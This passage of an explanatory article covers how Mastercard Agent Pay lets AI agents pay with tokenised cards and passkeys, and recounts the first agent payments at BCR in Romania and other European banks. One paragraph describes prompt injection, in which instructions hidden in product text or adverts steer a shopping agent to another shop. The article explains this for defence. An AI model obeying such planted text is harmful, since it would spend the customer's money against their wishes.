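# Mastercard Agent Pay and the first AI agent payments in Romania and South Korea

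## How online card payments work, and what changes when software places the order

Mastercard Agent Pay lets an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a person, pay with that person's card. Mastercard (2026) announced on 17 March that an agent had made South Korea's first live agent payment, for a car ride from Incheon airport to a hotel in Seoul. On 30 March, Shinhan Card, a large South Korean card company, announced a live test with Mastercard, the first by any card company in the country according to Asia Business Daily's *Shinhan Card Becomes First Korean Card Company*. In April, the bank BCR (Banca Comercială Română) and Mastercard announced Romania's first payment by an AI agent, a purchase on a Mastercard website, in a press release that Secunda TV carried.

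An agent payment (or "agentic payment" in the industry) is a payment that an AI agent submits on a person's behalf. The money takes the same route as in any other card payment, so most of the systems involved are decades old. What changes is the start of the purchase, where a person used to choose the goods, enter the card details and submit the order. In an ordinary purchase, the later steps depend heavily on that person.

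### A purchase of 100 euros

Suppose a customer in Romania buys running shoes for 100 euros from an online shop. The bank that gave the customer the card, called the issuer, approves or declines each payment. The shop, called the merchant, has a contract with an acquirer, a bank or processor that handles its card payments. The issuer and the acquirer may never have dealt with each other. A card network, such as Mastercard or Visa, carries messages between them and sets the rules that both have accepted. The network does not lend to the customer or keep the merchant's account.

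At the checkout, the customer enters a card number, expiry date and security code, or picks a card that the shop has on file. The first step is authentication, which checks that the person paying is really the customer. The card details are weak evidence of this, since anyone who has copied the card has them too. The checkout page therefore sends the order details to the issuer, which can ask the customer to confirm in a banking app. The app shows the shop's name and the amount, and the customer approves with a fingerprint or a PIN.

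Authorisation is a separate step, in which the issuer decides whether to approve the payment. The acquirer sends a request through the network with the card number, the amount, the merchant's name and line of business, and any proof of authentication. The issuer checks that the card is active and that the account has enough money or credit, estimates the risk of fraud, and replies, usually within a second or two. If it approves the payment, it reserves 100 euros, but no money moves yet. An issuer may decline a payment because the account is empty, even when the customer's identity is certain, and in many countries it may approve a small purchase without asking for proof of identity.

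When the shop ships the shoes, it tells its acquirer to collect the money, and the acquirer submits the final amount through the network, a step called clearing. The money moves at settlement, when the network works out what each bank owes the others and the banks transfer the net sums. EU law caps the fee an issuer may keep on a consumer debit card payment at 0.2%, so in this case the issuer passes on at least 99.80 euros. The acquirer subtracts its own charge and the network's fees and credits the shop with the rest, typically within a few days. Mastercard calls the whole sequence "switching", which the company profile in edgar.tools' *Mastercard Inc* describes as authorising, clearing and settling. The shop may still have to give the money back, because a customer who disputes the payment can ask the issuer for a chargeback, a reversal under the network's rules.

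### Tokens and the second factor

A stolen card number is valuable because it works at almost any online shop. Tokenisation removes most of that value by replacing the card number with a substitute, called a token. The network issues the token and keeps the table that links it to the real card. If the shoe shop saves the card for next time, it can store a token that works only at that shop, so anyone who copies its database gets numbers that other shops cannot use. A phone wallet such as Apple Pay holds a token that works only from that phone. At each payment, the token goes to the network, normally with a one-time code. The network checks both, looks up the real card number and forwards the request to the issuer.

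Tokenisation was routine long before AI agents made card payments. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said 40% of the network's transactions were tokenised in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard fails to capture full Capital One credit card renewal*. Agent Pay adds the Agentic Token, which Mastercard issues to one registered agent. Any token restricts where a card credential works, but authentication is still needed to check that the right person is behind a payment.

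European Union law sets a minimum standard for checking a payer's identity. Strong customer authentication, introduced by the EU's second Payment Services Directive, requires the payer to prove their identity with two independent factors. These must come from different categories: something the customer knows (a PIN), has (a phone), or is (a fingerprint). "Independent" means that a thief who gets one factor does not also get the other. For online payments, the approval must also be specific to one amount and one payee, which matters a good deal for agents. If the shop raised the price to 120 euros after the customer had approved 100, the approval would no longer count.

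The rules allow exceptions, such as small payments and the later instalments of a subscription. They apply to BCR but not to Shinhan Card or the American banks with which Mastercard started Agent Pay. One way to comply is to use a payment passkey, a cryptographic key on the customer's device that is unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Unlocking it provides both factors at once, the device and the fingerprint, face or PIN. Banca Transilvania, another Romanian bank, said it used a passkey in an agent payment pilot with Visa to comply with strong customer authentication.

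### When an agent fills in the form

Now suppose the customer tells an AI agent to find running shoes in size 42 for up to 100 euros and buy them. The crudest method is to give the agent the card number and let it use the shop's checkout page as a person would. This will work at some shops but not at many others, where the first obstacle is usually the shop's own defences.

Online merchants have spent years keeping automated visitors out. Resellers use bots to buy up concert tickets and limited-edition trainers, and criminals use them to test thousands of stolen card numbers on small purchases. So shops set puzzles meant to be hard for software, limit how fast a visitor can load pages, and block traffic from data centres. An agent that runs on a company's servers and loads pages quickly looks much like these bots, even though it is buying for a real customer. In the Agent Pay launch release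 from Mastercard (2025), the company's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, promised "new merchant interfaces to distinguish trusted agents from bad actors".

The main technical solution so far is Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to sign their web requests so that merchants can check who runs them. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, developed it with Microsoft, Shopify, Adyen and others, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that both Mastercard's and Visa's agent schemes use it. Mastercard also offers what it calls a "no-code" framework that lets merchants recognise certified agents with little integration work. A valid signature identifies the agent's operator but doesn't show whether the customer has given permission for a particular purchase.

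Agents also complicate fraud checks. Merchants and issuers score a payment partly on how the buyer behaves, including whether the customer has used the device before, where the connection comes from, how long the form took to fill in, and whether the purchase fits the customer's habits. An agent disrupts most of these signals at once. It may complete the form almost instantly, from a machine the issuer has never seen, in a data centre in another country. If the agent is popular, thousands of different cards will be used from the same few IP addresses, which is also what a card-testing attack looks like. An issuer that keeps its usual thresholds will decline honest customers, but relaxing them for anything resembling an agent makes fraud easier for thieves who run their own software. The issuer probably can't avoid this problem unless it can tell that an agent is involved, and which one. This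 is the argument for labelling agent payments, which Agent Pay does by requiring operators to register their agents and passing each agent's identity along with the transaction.

Authentication poses a more practical problem because an agent cannot provide a fingerprint. When the issuer asks for confirmation, the agent must stop and ask the customer to give it. Mastercard, in an account of its European pilots, wrote that until recently the shopping experience "would break at the moment of payment" because an agent could help someone decide what to buy but could not pay for it.

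The hardest problem is confirming that the agent ordered what the customer asked for. Suppose the agent passes every check but mistakenly orders the right shoes in a toddler's size 24. The customer is genuine, the issuer has approved the payment and the money has moved, but no check compared the order with the customer's request. The authorisation request normally carries an amount and a merchant's name, with no list of goods. The merchant knows what the agent ordered but has never seen the customer's instruction. In an ordinary purchase nobody needs to see one, because the customer fills the basket and the order is reasonable evidence of what they wanted. When an agent fills the basket, the order may differ from the customer's request, and the card system has no record of that request.

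In June 2025 Mastercard's chief AI and data officer, Greg Ulrich, said that tracking liability and consent "is something we must get right" (FStech, *Citi and US Bank first to try out Mastercard’s Agent Pay*). Three months later two other Mastercard executives, Fourez and Haymond, wrote in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* (2025) that the company was developing a verifiable credential with the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The credential, in effect a digitally signed statement, would confirm the amount, merchant and product and convey the customer's intent. In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase was restricting the use of its cards through AI agents, while banks and merchants warned of fraud and legal uncertainty, according to Bursa's *Banks are afraid to let artificial intelligence spend customers' money* (2026).

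How much this matters depends on how much the customer delegates. With approval at purchase, the agent prepares the order and the customer reviews and confirms it before the agent pays. The customer can catch a wrong size, and the European requirement of one amount and one payee works much as it does for any other purchase. With limits set in advance, the customer fixes a budget, a list of merchants or other bounds, and the agent later buys without asking again. The agent could then buy the toddler's shoes, because they cost less than the 100-euro limit.

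Subscriptions, which charge a card regularly without the customer approving each payment, show that a card network can handle a standing permission. Mastercard's launch release names them among the existing services on which Agentic Tokens build. But a subscriber chooses the merchant and the terms at the outset, so each later charge can be compared with them. An agent with a budget chooses the merchant, product and price after the customer has given permission, which leaves much less to compare its purchase with.

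### Agent Pay before 2026

Mastercard announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, in a release that almost entirely described plans. Agents would have to register before they could pay, customers would have "complete control" over what an agent could buy, and everyone from the merchant to the issuer would be able to recognise an agent's transaction. Microsoft was the first AI partner, with IBM for business purchasing and the payment processors Braintree and Checkout.com on the merchants' side. In Mastercard's example, a woman is planning her thirtieth birthday party, and her agent suggests outfits to suit the venue and the weather forecast, then buys them "based on her preferences and feedback". Mastercard did not specify whether she would confirm the final order.

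On 10 September, Mastercard (2025) said that people with Mastercard cards issued by Citi and U.S. Bank would be the first to try Agent Pay, once start-ups such as payOS, Firmly.AI and Basis Theory had gone live with it. All other US cardholders were to follow by the holiday season. The company also introduced Agent Sign-Up, a way for developers to identify their agents to Mastercard.

On 29 September payOS, which builds payment software for AI agents, announced with Mastercard the first live payment made with an Agentic Token, as PYMNTS's *PayOS, Mastercard Complete First AI Payment* reported. The announcement, which nocash.ro's *Agentic commerce* (2025) reprinted, covers consent, authentication and fraud protection in general terms but omits what the agent bought, from which merchant and for how much. It establishes that a token went through the network and completed a payment, but it reveals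 very little about how the agent shopped. PayOS later ran the technical side of the BCR purchase in Romania.

In the same week, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a feature for buying goods inside ChatGPT, and Fourez and Haymond wrote that Agent Pay could now work on OpenAI's platform. They described Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders as "already enabled" and said the rest of the country would follow in mid-November. On 30 October Miebach told investors that the network's first agent payment had taken place "this quarter". This was probably the payOS transaction, although Digital Commerce 360's report of the call does not identify it.

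PYMNTS's *Mastercard Leans Into Agentic Commerce and Stablecoins While Card Volumes Rise* reports that, by the time Mastercard presented its fourth-quarter results, it had finished enabling its US issuers, which means their cards can take part in agent payments. It expected to do the same in the rest of the world by the end of March 2026. Miebach's summary was "It's early days, but we are ready." A customer still needs an agent that supports Agent Pay and something to buy with it, and the 2025 announcements contained no figure for how many people had both.

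## How Mastercard Agent Pay carries out a payment

Suppose the customer again wants running shoes in size 42 for up to 100 euros, but now uses an agent that its operator has registered with Mastercard. The agent pays with a token that Mastercard issued for its use, and it never receives the card number. The customer confirms the purchase with a fingerprint, and the shop can check a signature on each page request the agent sends.

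The Agent Pay Acceptance Framework is the set of rules for dealings between agents and shops. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), introduced it on 14 October 2025 in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. Mastercard's technical guide for merchants describes three levels of integration. At the first, covered in Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, the shop changes almost nothing and the agent uses the same pages as a person would. Because the guide is for shops, it covers what reaches a checkout in detail but what passes between the agent's operator and Mastercard only briefly.

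### Registering the agent

An operator must first get its agent certified, for which Mastercard lists four requirements. The agent must confirm the customer's identity and get explicit authorisation before it starts a purchase. It must pay with tokens and never store raw card data. It must record and pass on exactly what the customer requested, including quantities and constraints. It must also follow privacy law and the network's rules on data. The requirement to record requests exactly is hard for software built on a language model to meet, because the model can misread an instruction. Mastercard's list includes no minimum accuracy for this requirement.

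During onboarding the operator also creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key for making signatures and puts the public key in Mastercard's directory so that shops can check them. Mastercard then adds the agent to a registry of trusted agents. A shop can query the registry itself or leave this to the company that filters its web traffic.

Registration mainly protects against impostors. Any program can use the name of a well-known shopping assistant, but it can't sign as that assistant without the private key.

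### Enrolling a card and issuing the token

The customer signs in to the agent's platform, adds a card and authorises the agent to buy. The platform requests a token from the network, which issues one that may work only once, only at one merchant or only for a limited time, depending on what the customer authorised.

A thief who copies the token would also need a cryptogram to spend it. A cryptogram is a one-time code that validates the token. According to Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants*, a company that holds a token in Mastercard's general token service must fetch a cryptogram for each transaction. Mastercard explained in a 2023 announcement about India that only the company that requested the token can ask for one. So the thief would also have to impersonate the agent's operator when contacting Mastercard.

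Mastercard claims in its merchant guide that even a compromised agent "yields no usable payment data". This is true of copied data, but an attacker who controls the agent could have it request a payment in the normal way. Only the limits on the token and the customer's confirmation could then stop the payment.

Few AI developers will want to build all of this, so a group of intermediaries does it for them. Mastercard names payOS, Firmly.AI and Basis Theory among these companies. Basis Theory's *Own the Browser Verification Flow* describes the process from the vendor's side:

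1. The developer creates an "allowance", Basis Theory's name for a permission to spend. It stays inactive until the customer approves it.
2. The customer clicks a button, and Mastercard's own approval page opens in a new window or tab. The page refuses to load inside another website, a common defence against sites that lay their own buttons over someone else's.
3. The customer confirms with a passkey. A customer who doesn't have one creates it during the same visit.
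4. The customer's browser reports that the window has finished. Basis Theory treats this only as a cue to ask Mastercard's servers whether the approval went through.
5. If Mastercard confirms it, the allowance becomes active and the developer can obtain a payment credential.

The server check is needed because a malicious page could forge the browser's message. Each approval covers one allowance and doesn't give the agent open-ended use of the card. All this comes from one vendor's account of its own product, and payOS, which handled the technical side of the BCR purchase, may do it differently.

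### How a passkey confirms the purchase

A passkey is also a pair of keys, but the private key belongs to the customer. The customer's phone creates the pair, keeps the private key in protected storage, and sends the public key to the service that will later check signatures.

To confirm a payment, the server sends the phone a challenge, a long random number it has never used before. The phone asks for a fingerprint, face or PIN and checks it locally, so the fingerprint never leaves the phone. If the check succeeds, the phone unlocks the private key and signs the challenge together with the domain of the site requesting the signature. The server then checks the signature with the public key.

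This prevents several common frauds. A criminal who breaks into the server finds only public keys, which can't sign anything. A recorded signature can't be reused because the next challenge will be different. A fake site can't use the passkey because the browser offers it only to the domain for which the customer created it. With codes sent by text message, by contrast, a fraudster can phone customers and talk them into reading one out.

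To confirm a particular purchase, the server has to link the challenge to an order, for example by storing the amount and the merchant's name with it, because the challenge itself is only a random number. If the price then changes, the signature no longer matches the order and the server must request a new signature. This is how a passkey can meet the European requirement that each approval apply to one amount and one payee.

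Where the law requires strong customer authentication, Mastercard expects agents to obtain consent for each transaction, including the merchant, the amount and the purchase details. For scheduled or delayed purchases, the agent must verify the cardholder beforehand rather than at the time of purchase. This is simple enough for a concert ticket with a known seller and price, but much harder to reconcile with the European rule when the agent has yet to choose the shop.

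For now the problem is mostly theoretical. According to Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, an agent can watch for a price drop, but the customer generally has to come back to approve and complete the purchase. Mastercard describes the next stage as purchases that would need no second confirmation and would rely on limits set in advance.

### Getting a token through an ordinary checkout form

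The shop's checkout form has boxes for a card number, an expiry date and a three-digit security code. The token has the same format as a card number, so it fits in the first box. But the cryptogram is much too long for the security code box, and an ordinary form has nowhere else to put it.

Mastercard's solution is the Dynamic Token Verification Code, a short one-time code that goes where the security code normally would. Fourez uses the name for the whole credential that the agent submits. Mastercard's documentation for virtual card tokens, a closely related product, uses the name only for the code, which comes with a token number and an expiry date that don't change. In the documentation's sample request, the developer states the merchant and an amount of $100 before Mastercard returns the code.

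The Mastercard patent application *Payment Transaction Process Employing Dynamic Account Expiry and Dynamic Token Verification Code* (Tran, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to compute such a code. A computer joins the token number to numeric data about the transaction and signs the result with a secret key, which produces another string of digits. The first three digits become the security code, and the next four, after a transformation, become the expiry date. If the string began 4170926, for instance, the code would be 417 and the date would come from 0926. The payment system verifies both when the payment request arrives, so someone who intercepts the details can't use them for another purchase.

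The application describes how the method could work, but Agent Pay may not work this way today. One difference is that the virtual card documentation has a fixed expiry date, which affects security. A three-digit code has only 1,000 possible values, so a thief who has the token number and expiry date would have a one in 1,000 chance with each guess. The code is therefore safe only if the network or the issuer blocks repeated attempts.

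The shoe shop benefits because it doesn't have to change its form. If criminals plant a program on the page that copies what customers type, they get a token with a code that the agent has already used.

### Why an agent may not use a saved card

Mastercard lets the agent log in to the customer's account at the shoe shop but forbids it to pay with a card saved there, even though that would be easiest.

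The customer has to enrol the card with the agent even though the shop already has it, because using the saved card would hide the agent from the issuer. The shop would send the credential it keeps for this customer, and the issuer would see a returning customer making a routine purchase, so it couldn't apply its rules for agents. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* also mentions a higher risk of declined payments, fraud alerts and complicated disputes.

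Mastercard tells merchants they don't need to do anything to enforce this ban, because "the agents manage this limitation". The ban therefore depends on certified agents obeying it. A merchant that can't tell an agent from a person won't notice when an uncertified agent logs in and uses the saved card.

### Checking the agent's signature

The agent can reach the checkout only if the shop lets it in, which Web Bot Auth handles. In Mastercard's sample request, an agent asks an example shop for the "widget-pro" product page. The request has three additional headers: one identifies a key directory, another lists what the agent has signed and on what terms, and the third contains the signature.

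| Part of the request | In Mastercard's sample | What the shop should check |
|---|---|---|
| Key directory | Mastercard's Agent Pay directory | It trusts this directory |
| Key identifier | A string of 43 characters | The directory has a public key with this identifier |
| Signed parts | The shop's domain and the path of the page | They match the request that arrived |
| Created | 1735689600 (midnight UTC on 1 January 2025) | This time has passed |
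| Expires | 1735693200 (one hour later) | This time is still to come, and is at most 480 seconds after creation |
| Nonce | A long random string | It hasn't recently received the same string |
| Tag | "Agent-pay-auth" | The tag belongs to a scheme it accepts |

The agent puts the domain, the path and the other terms into a short text and signs it with its private key. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If someone attaches the signature to a request for another page or another shop, the two texts differ and the check fails.

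An exact copy is harder to catch because its signature is genuine. In a replay attack, someone records a valid request and sends it again. To detect the copy, the shop checks its nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, against those it has already seen. The shop can't store every nonce forever, so Mastercard has it keep each one for eight minutes and reject any signature valid for longer than that.

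Mastercard's sample breaks this rule. Its expiry time is 3,600 seconds after its creation time, so a shop that follows the checklist would reject the request even if it arrived a second after the agent signed it. Both numbers were still in the guide on 29 November 2026.

The limit prevents an attacker from reusing a copied request after the shop has deleted its nonce. If a shop accepted signatures for an hour but stored nonces for only eight minutes, an attacker could copy a request at noon and successfully resend it at 12:20. The signature would still be valid, and the shop would no longer have the nonce on record. With a limit of 480 seconds, the signature expires before the shop deletes the nonce. A shop could instead store each nonce until its signature expires, however long that takes. The guide's sample code does this, but it also enforces the 480-second limit.

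That code also wrongly accepts only the two tags that Visa uses, so it would reject Mastercard's sample for its tag before checking the times, although the checklist on the same page includes Mastercard's tag. A second sample, from ChatGPT's agent mode, is also valid for 3,600 seconds and has a generic tag. These are documentation mistakes and don't show a weakness in live payments, but a developer who copied the code unchanged would reject the agents that Mastercard has certified.

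The shop also has to choose which directories to trust, because an impostor can publish its own directory with its own key and send requests with valid signatures. Mastercard has merchants add the card networks' directories to a list of trusted sources if their traffic-filtering company, such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly, hasn't already done so. Mastercard recommends letting these companies run the whole check before a request reaches the shop, because the shop then needs no new code.

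The signature in the sample covers the domain and path but not the contents of any form. The shop can use it to identify the agent that requested a page, but not to check what the agent typed there.

### From the shop to the issuer

Once the agent submits the form, the shop's processor passes the token to the network, which exchanges it for the real card number as it would any other token. Large processors can do more of the work. Fiserv, for example, is adopting the Acceptance Framework and will request network tokens on behalf of its merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform*.

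Many online shops use a system called 3-D Secure to trigger the issuer's request for confirmation, but this typically fails when an agent is checking out. Mastercard advises shops to skip this step for recognised agents, or to expect it to fail and not refuse the payment for that reason alone.

The advice makes sense if the customer has already used a passkey, but a shop that follows it gives up a check it can see and relies on one that took place elsewhere. In the EU, the issuer also needs evidence of strong customer authentication, and may have to decline the payment if the passkey result doesn't reach it another way. A newer version of 3-D Secure may help, because it lets the customer approve a notification in the banking app separately from the checkout. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is also writing specifications for agent payments.

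The payment request carries data that identifies the certified agent. Mastercard reported that in Australia's first Agent Pay transactions, which included buying cinema tickets with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant could all see that an agent had paid. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes live agentic payment transactions across Latin America* gives a similar account of tests in controlled environments in the region.

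The issuer still decides whether to approve the payment, but it can now treat a connection from an unfamiliar data centre as routine for a registered agent. It could also set a lower spending limit for agents or decline their payments altogether. Issuers are still working out such rules. In a statement Mastercard published after the Latin American tests, Sinead O'Connor, who runs consumer banking at Banamex in Mexico, spoke of the need to keep "evolving issuer controls".

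### Agents without certification

Many agents have no connection to Agent Pay, including open-source agents such as OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent, which people can install on their own computers and use to shop. These agents have no card network credentials. Mastercard's advice on them has softened since October 2025, when Fourez presented the framework as a way to admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic". In its later playbook, Mastercard calls indiscriminate blocking the worst response and compares it to blocking mobile browsers in 2010.

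Mastercard now recommends that shops let any agent browse, unless it behaves maliciously, and add checks at checkout. A shop can require the customer to log in, send a code by email or text message, cap the size of the order or use 3-D Secure. An agent with no identification should face more of these checks, along with limits on how fast it can load pages. A person at the computer may be able to complete 3-D Secure when the agent gets stuck.

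ChatGPT's agent mode signs its requests, so a shop can tell that OpenAI runs it, but Mastercard's playbook lists it among agents without card network credentials. A purchase through a well-known assistant is therefore not necessarily an Agent Pay payment.

If an uncertified agent has the customer's real card number, anyone who breaks into the computer can steal it and use it elsewhere. The issuer may not know that an agent was involved in a purchase. Mastercard also warns that purchases through uncertified agents lack the dispute resolution and purchase protection available with certified ones.

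A merchant may still refuse these agents. In March 2026, a US federal court ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that a user's consent is not permission from the platform, and Mastercard takes this to mean that merchants may control which agents enter their systems.

### What shops can add

At the second level, the agent still fills in forms, but the shop adapts its pages and checks more of what it receives. The shop might build a checkout page for agents, without pop-ups or newsletter offers. It can also accept an identity token, a signed statement from Mastercard about who the customer is, and use it to give that customer loyalty points or member prices.

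The main security addition covers the form contents, which the Web Bot Auth signature leaves out. The agent computes a hash, a short fingerprint of data, from the token number, expiry date and security code it is about to enter. It signs the hash with the same private key as its page request and includes the same nonce. The shop then computes its own hash from the details it receives in the form. If a malicious script has replaced those details, the two hashes won't match, and Mastercard has the shop decline the payment. The hash doesn't cover the basket, so it can't detect whether the agent chose the wrong product.

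A criminal can also copy the shoe shop's website under a slightly different domain name, and an agent may miss the difference. Mastercard plans to let agents look up a merchant in a directory of verified businesses before they pay, but this feature was still in development when Mastercard wrote the guide.

Most of these defences do not stop prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and meant to make the agent act against its user's wishes. A product description, an advertisement or the lettering in a photograph could contain an instruction to go to another shop. An agent that obeys is still certified, with a valid signature and a working token. Mastercard advises shops to clean up text from suppliers and users and to remove advertisements from the pages that agents see. This helps only at honest shops, so it is still important for customers to read the order before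 confirming it.

At the third level, the agent sends its order directly to the shop's software instead of filling in forms, with a full cryptogram in place of the three-digit code. It must also send an "intent", a structured record of what the customer asked for. In the sequence described in Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, the agent records the products, merchant, budget and conditions and registers them with Mastercard, which returns an identifier and the payment credentials. At the checkout, the shop then compares the order with the registered intent before it takes the payment. Verifiable Intent, an open specification that Mastercard maintains, can add the customer's signed authorisation to this record.

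The comparison might catch the toddler's shoes, which passed every check in an ordinary card payment. Mastercard tells shops to reject an order if the total is too high or the merchant is wrong, and to flag it for review if only the items differ. In the guide's example, the field that would hold the shoe size is optional. The agent also writes the record, so if it misunderstood the customer from the start, it could register size 24 and then order that size.

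Few shops need to build this yet, and Mastercard recommends that most focus on the first two levels. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for such orders, is available to eligible US merchants in Google's AI search and the Gemini app. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the first large attempt at this kind of purchase, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen merchants had joined.

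## Romania: a BCR customer's purchase on Priceless.com

In April 2026, an AI agent bought an "experience" on Priceless.com for a customer of BCR, one of Romania's largest banks and part of the Austrian group Erste. Mastercard uses the site to offer its cardholders tastings, dinners, concerts and similar outings. BCR and Mastercard presented the purchase as Romania's first live, authenticated payment by an AI agent.

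Most of the public information about the payment comes from their joint press release, which Secunda TV carried in Romanian. Only two sentences of the release describe the purchase. According to them, the agent bought the experience, payOS managed the process from end to end, Agentic Tokens replaced the card number, and the system verified the customer's identity along the way. The release doesn't give the day of the payment.

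It also mentions payment passkeys, but as a general feature of Agent Pay. The customer almost certainly used one. *Mastercard and BCR test the first commercial payment via AI agent*, from the Romanian business site The Bizz, reports that a passkey authenticated this payment. *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce*, by Mastercard executive van de Walle (2026), reports the same for a series of European payments that includes BCR's.

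The customer probably confirmed with a passkey after the agent had chosen an experience, because European law ties each approval to a specific amount and payee, and the amount is not set until there is an order. If so, the customer gave approval at the time of purchase and could have refused. The companies describe the consent as explicit, which is consistent with this timing, but a customer can also give explicit consent to a budget.

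### What the companies did not disclose

Mastercard and BCR did not disclose which experience the customer bought or its price, and they did not name the customer, the AI model or the company that operated the agent. PayOS ran the process, but that could mean anything from supplying the agent to connecting someone else's agent to Mastercard. The customer may have been a BCR employee, since banks often try new products on their own staff first.

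The customer's instruction matters much more than the price in assessing this payment, because without it nobody outside the project can tell how much the agent chose for itself. The press release is equally consistent with a specific request and an open-ended one. If the customer asked for two places at a particular wine tasting on Saturday, the agent had to find the right page and complete the order, which a simple script could do. If the customer asked for something fun to do at the weekend for under 300 lei (about 60 euros), the agent had to compare what was on offer, check dates and guess at the customer's tastes.

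The Bizz wrote that the model shifts "the execution decision" to software without removing human control. This wording allows for the possibility that a person chose the product and the agent only carried out the purchase. The article says customers could delegate selecting products and comparing offers to agents, but it doesn't say that BCR's agent did either.

The companies also call the payment fully verifiable. That presumably refers to records that Mastercard, BCR and payOS hold, because they published nothing an outsider could check. They don't mention Verifiable Intent, so nothing indicates that this payment carried a signed record of what the customer authorised.

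### Buying from Mastercard's own shop

Mastercard set the rules for this payment, issued the token, provided the passkey service and owned the shop, Priceless.com. The release names only two other companies, BCR and payOS. An acquirer must have handled the payment for the shop, but the companies did not identify it.

The purchase was still a real test for BCR, because it used a real card and real money and the bank had to approve a payment that came from software. An issuer's fraud checks may well decline such a payment if they treat it like any other. Cosmin Vladimirescu, Mastercard's general manager for Romania and Croatia, said in the release that issuers have full visibility of the process. But a bank that knows a test payment is coming can make sure its filters let it through, so one approved payment doesn't show how BCR's systems would handle payments from thousands of agents without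 notice.

The payment shows much less about whether other shops would accept agents, because Mastercard owns Priceless.com, designed the payment system and wanted the purchase to succeed. An independent shop might have blocked the agent at the first page, or decided that a few sales to agents weren't worth the trouble.

BCR's agent may not have used the pages that ordinary visitors see. *Hungary's First, AI Agent-Initiated Live Transaction* (Diplomacy & Trade, 2026) reports that the agent in a similar Hungarian payment "connected to the Priceless platform", which could mean a direct link between two pieces of software. If BCR's agent had such a link, the purchase didn't test whether it could use an ordinary checkout form. The agent also didn't have to deal with a fake shop, or with a seller who had hidden instructions in a product description.

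Still, there are good reasons to start this way. If the shop and the technical set-up stay the same and only the bank changes, a failed payment probably means there is a problem at the bank. Mastercard can also easily repeat the test in other countries without having to persuade a local retailer to take part in each one.

Van de Walle, who runs Mastercard's core payments business in Europe, treats acceptance by merchants as a separate task that is still under way. Van de Walle describes a payment that Mastercard completed with the Dutch bank ING and the payment processor Worldline, rather than the ones on Priceless.com, as a step towards "real merchant capability". Every part of that payment process was based in Europe. In Romania, an agent has since bought from a separate retailer, the Lego store Brick Depot, in a pilot with Visa that Banca Transilvania's *Real-Time Agent-Based Commerce*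 (2026) announced on 2 July.

### The same purchase across Europe

BCR's payment was one of a long series. The Spanish bank Santander and Mastercard (2026) announced Europe's first AI agent payment on 2 March 2026. Santander made the payment in a controlled environment but ran it through its live payment systems to check its procedures and controls under real conditions. PayOS again managed the process. Unlike the BCR release, this one states plainly that the pilot "does not constitute a commercial rollout at this stage". Santander planned further testing with more uses and partners.

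The Santander announcement doesn't name the shop or the goods. It describes agents that pay "within predefined limits and permissions", but that is what Agent Pay allows, not necessarily what happened in this purchase. According to van de Walle, Santander's customer also confirmed with a passkey.

Digital Watch's *Santander and Mastercard complete Europe's first AI agent payment* links the Santander payment to two Microsoft products, Azure OpenAI Service and Copilot Studio. The official announcement mentions neither. Microsoft was Mastercard's first AI partner when Agent Pay launched in 2025, so the article may have confused that general partnership with the details of this payment. The article is therefore weak evidence of which AI model Santander's agent used, and it provides no evidence about the model behind BCR's agent.

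By 2 June, van de Walle had listed 36 institutions that had publicly completed such payments, with BCR the only Romanian one. According to him, each payment was made by an agent buying something on Priceless.com, with technical support from payOS. If Santander was the first, the other 35 followed within three months. The list counts sister banks separately, including UniCredit's banks in Austria, Bulgaria and Poland, and BCR and Erste's Austrian bank, so it is a little less broad than it looks. Two of the institutions, Bank Hapoalim and Isracard, are Israeli.

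According to van de Walle, every Mastercard issuer in Europe was already "enabled at a network level" for Agent Pay on the same date, so a place on the list doesn't mean that a bank's cards can do something other cards can't. The listed banks had also made and announced a payment.

The Finnish purchase by Nordea, a large Nordic bank, gives a better idea of what these agents bought. Nordea's agent ordered a coffee-tasting package on Priceless.com on the consumer's instructions and charged it to a Nordea Mastercard. PayOS supported the process and Agentic Tokens protected the card details, as in Romania. Nordea calls this Finland's first "AI-assisted" purchase and payment, a more modest phrase than most of the other banks used. The purchase isn't on van de Walle's list, so either it came later or the list was incomplete.

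OTP Bank in Hungary also bought a coffee tasting, and the report of that purchase has the most detail about what the agent did. Diplomacy & Trade reported that the agent recommended the tasting, reserved it and paid a deposit. A recommendation implies that the agent chose among several options, or at least proposed one. BCR's agent may have done the same, since the shop and technical partner were the same, but the Romanian announcement mentions only the purchase.

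| Bank | Announced | What the agent bought | What the companies said about the agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santander, Spain | 2 March 2026 | Not disclosed | It carried out the payment |
| BCR, Romania | April 2026 | An experience, not named | It bought the experience for the customer |
| OTP Bank, Hungary | Early May 2026 | A coffee tasting (deposit only) | It recommended, reserved and paid |
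| Nordea, Finland | 2026 | A coffee-tasting package | It handled purchase and payment on the consumer's instructions |

More agent payments followed after van de Walle's list came out. Mastercard (2026) announced Ukraine's first, with PrivatBank, on 23 June. Moldova's first followed on 8 July, in Mastercard's (2026) pilot with the banks maib and Moldindconbank. Mastercard also made a live payment with a Portuguese card at an event in Lisbon. Paulo Raposo, Mastercard's country manager for Portugal, said that Portuguese cards were technically ready and that only commercial deployment remained, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard completes agentic transaction with Portuguese card credentials*.

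### Stated reasons, and doubts in the Romanian press

Mastercard said the Romanian payment was meant to help it learn. Vladimirescu said in the release that working with partners such as BCR helps Mastercard improve its infrastructure and prepare for large-scale adoption. Mastercard also said it would keep working with partners across Europe to bring agent payments to more industries.

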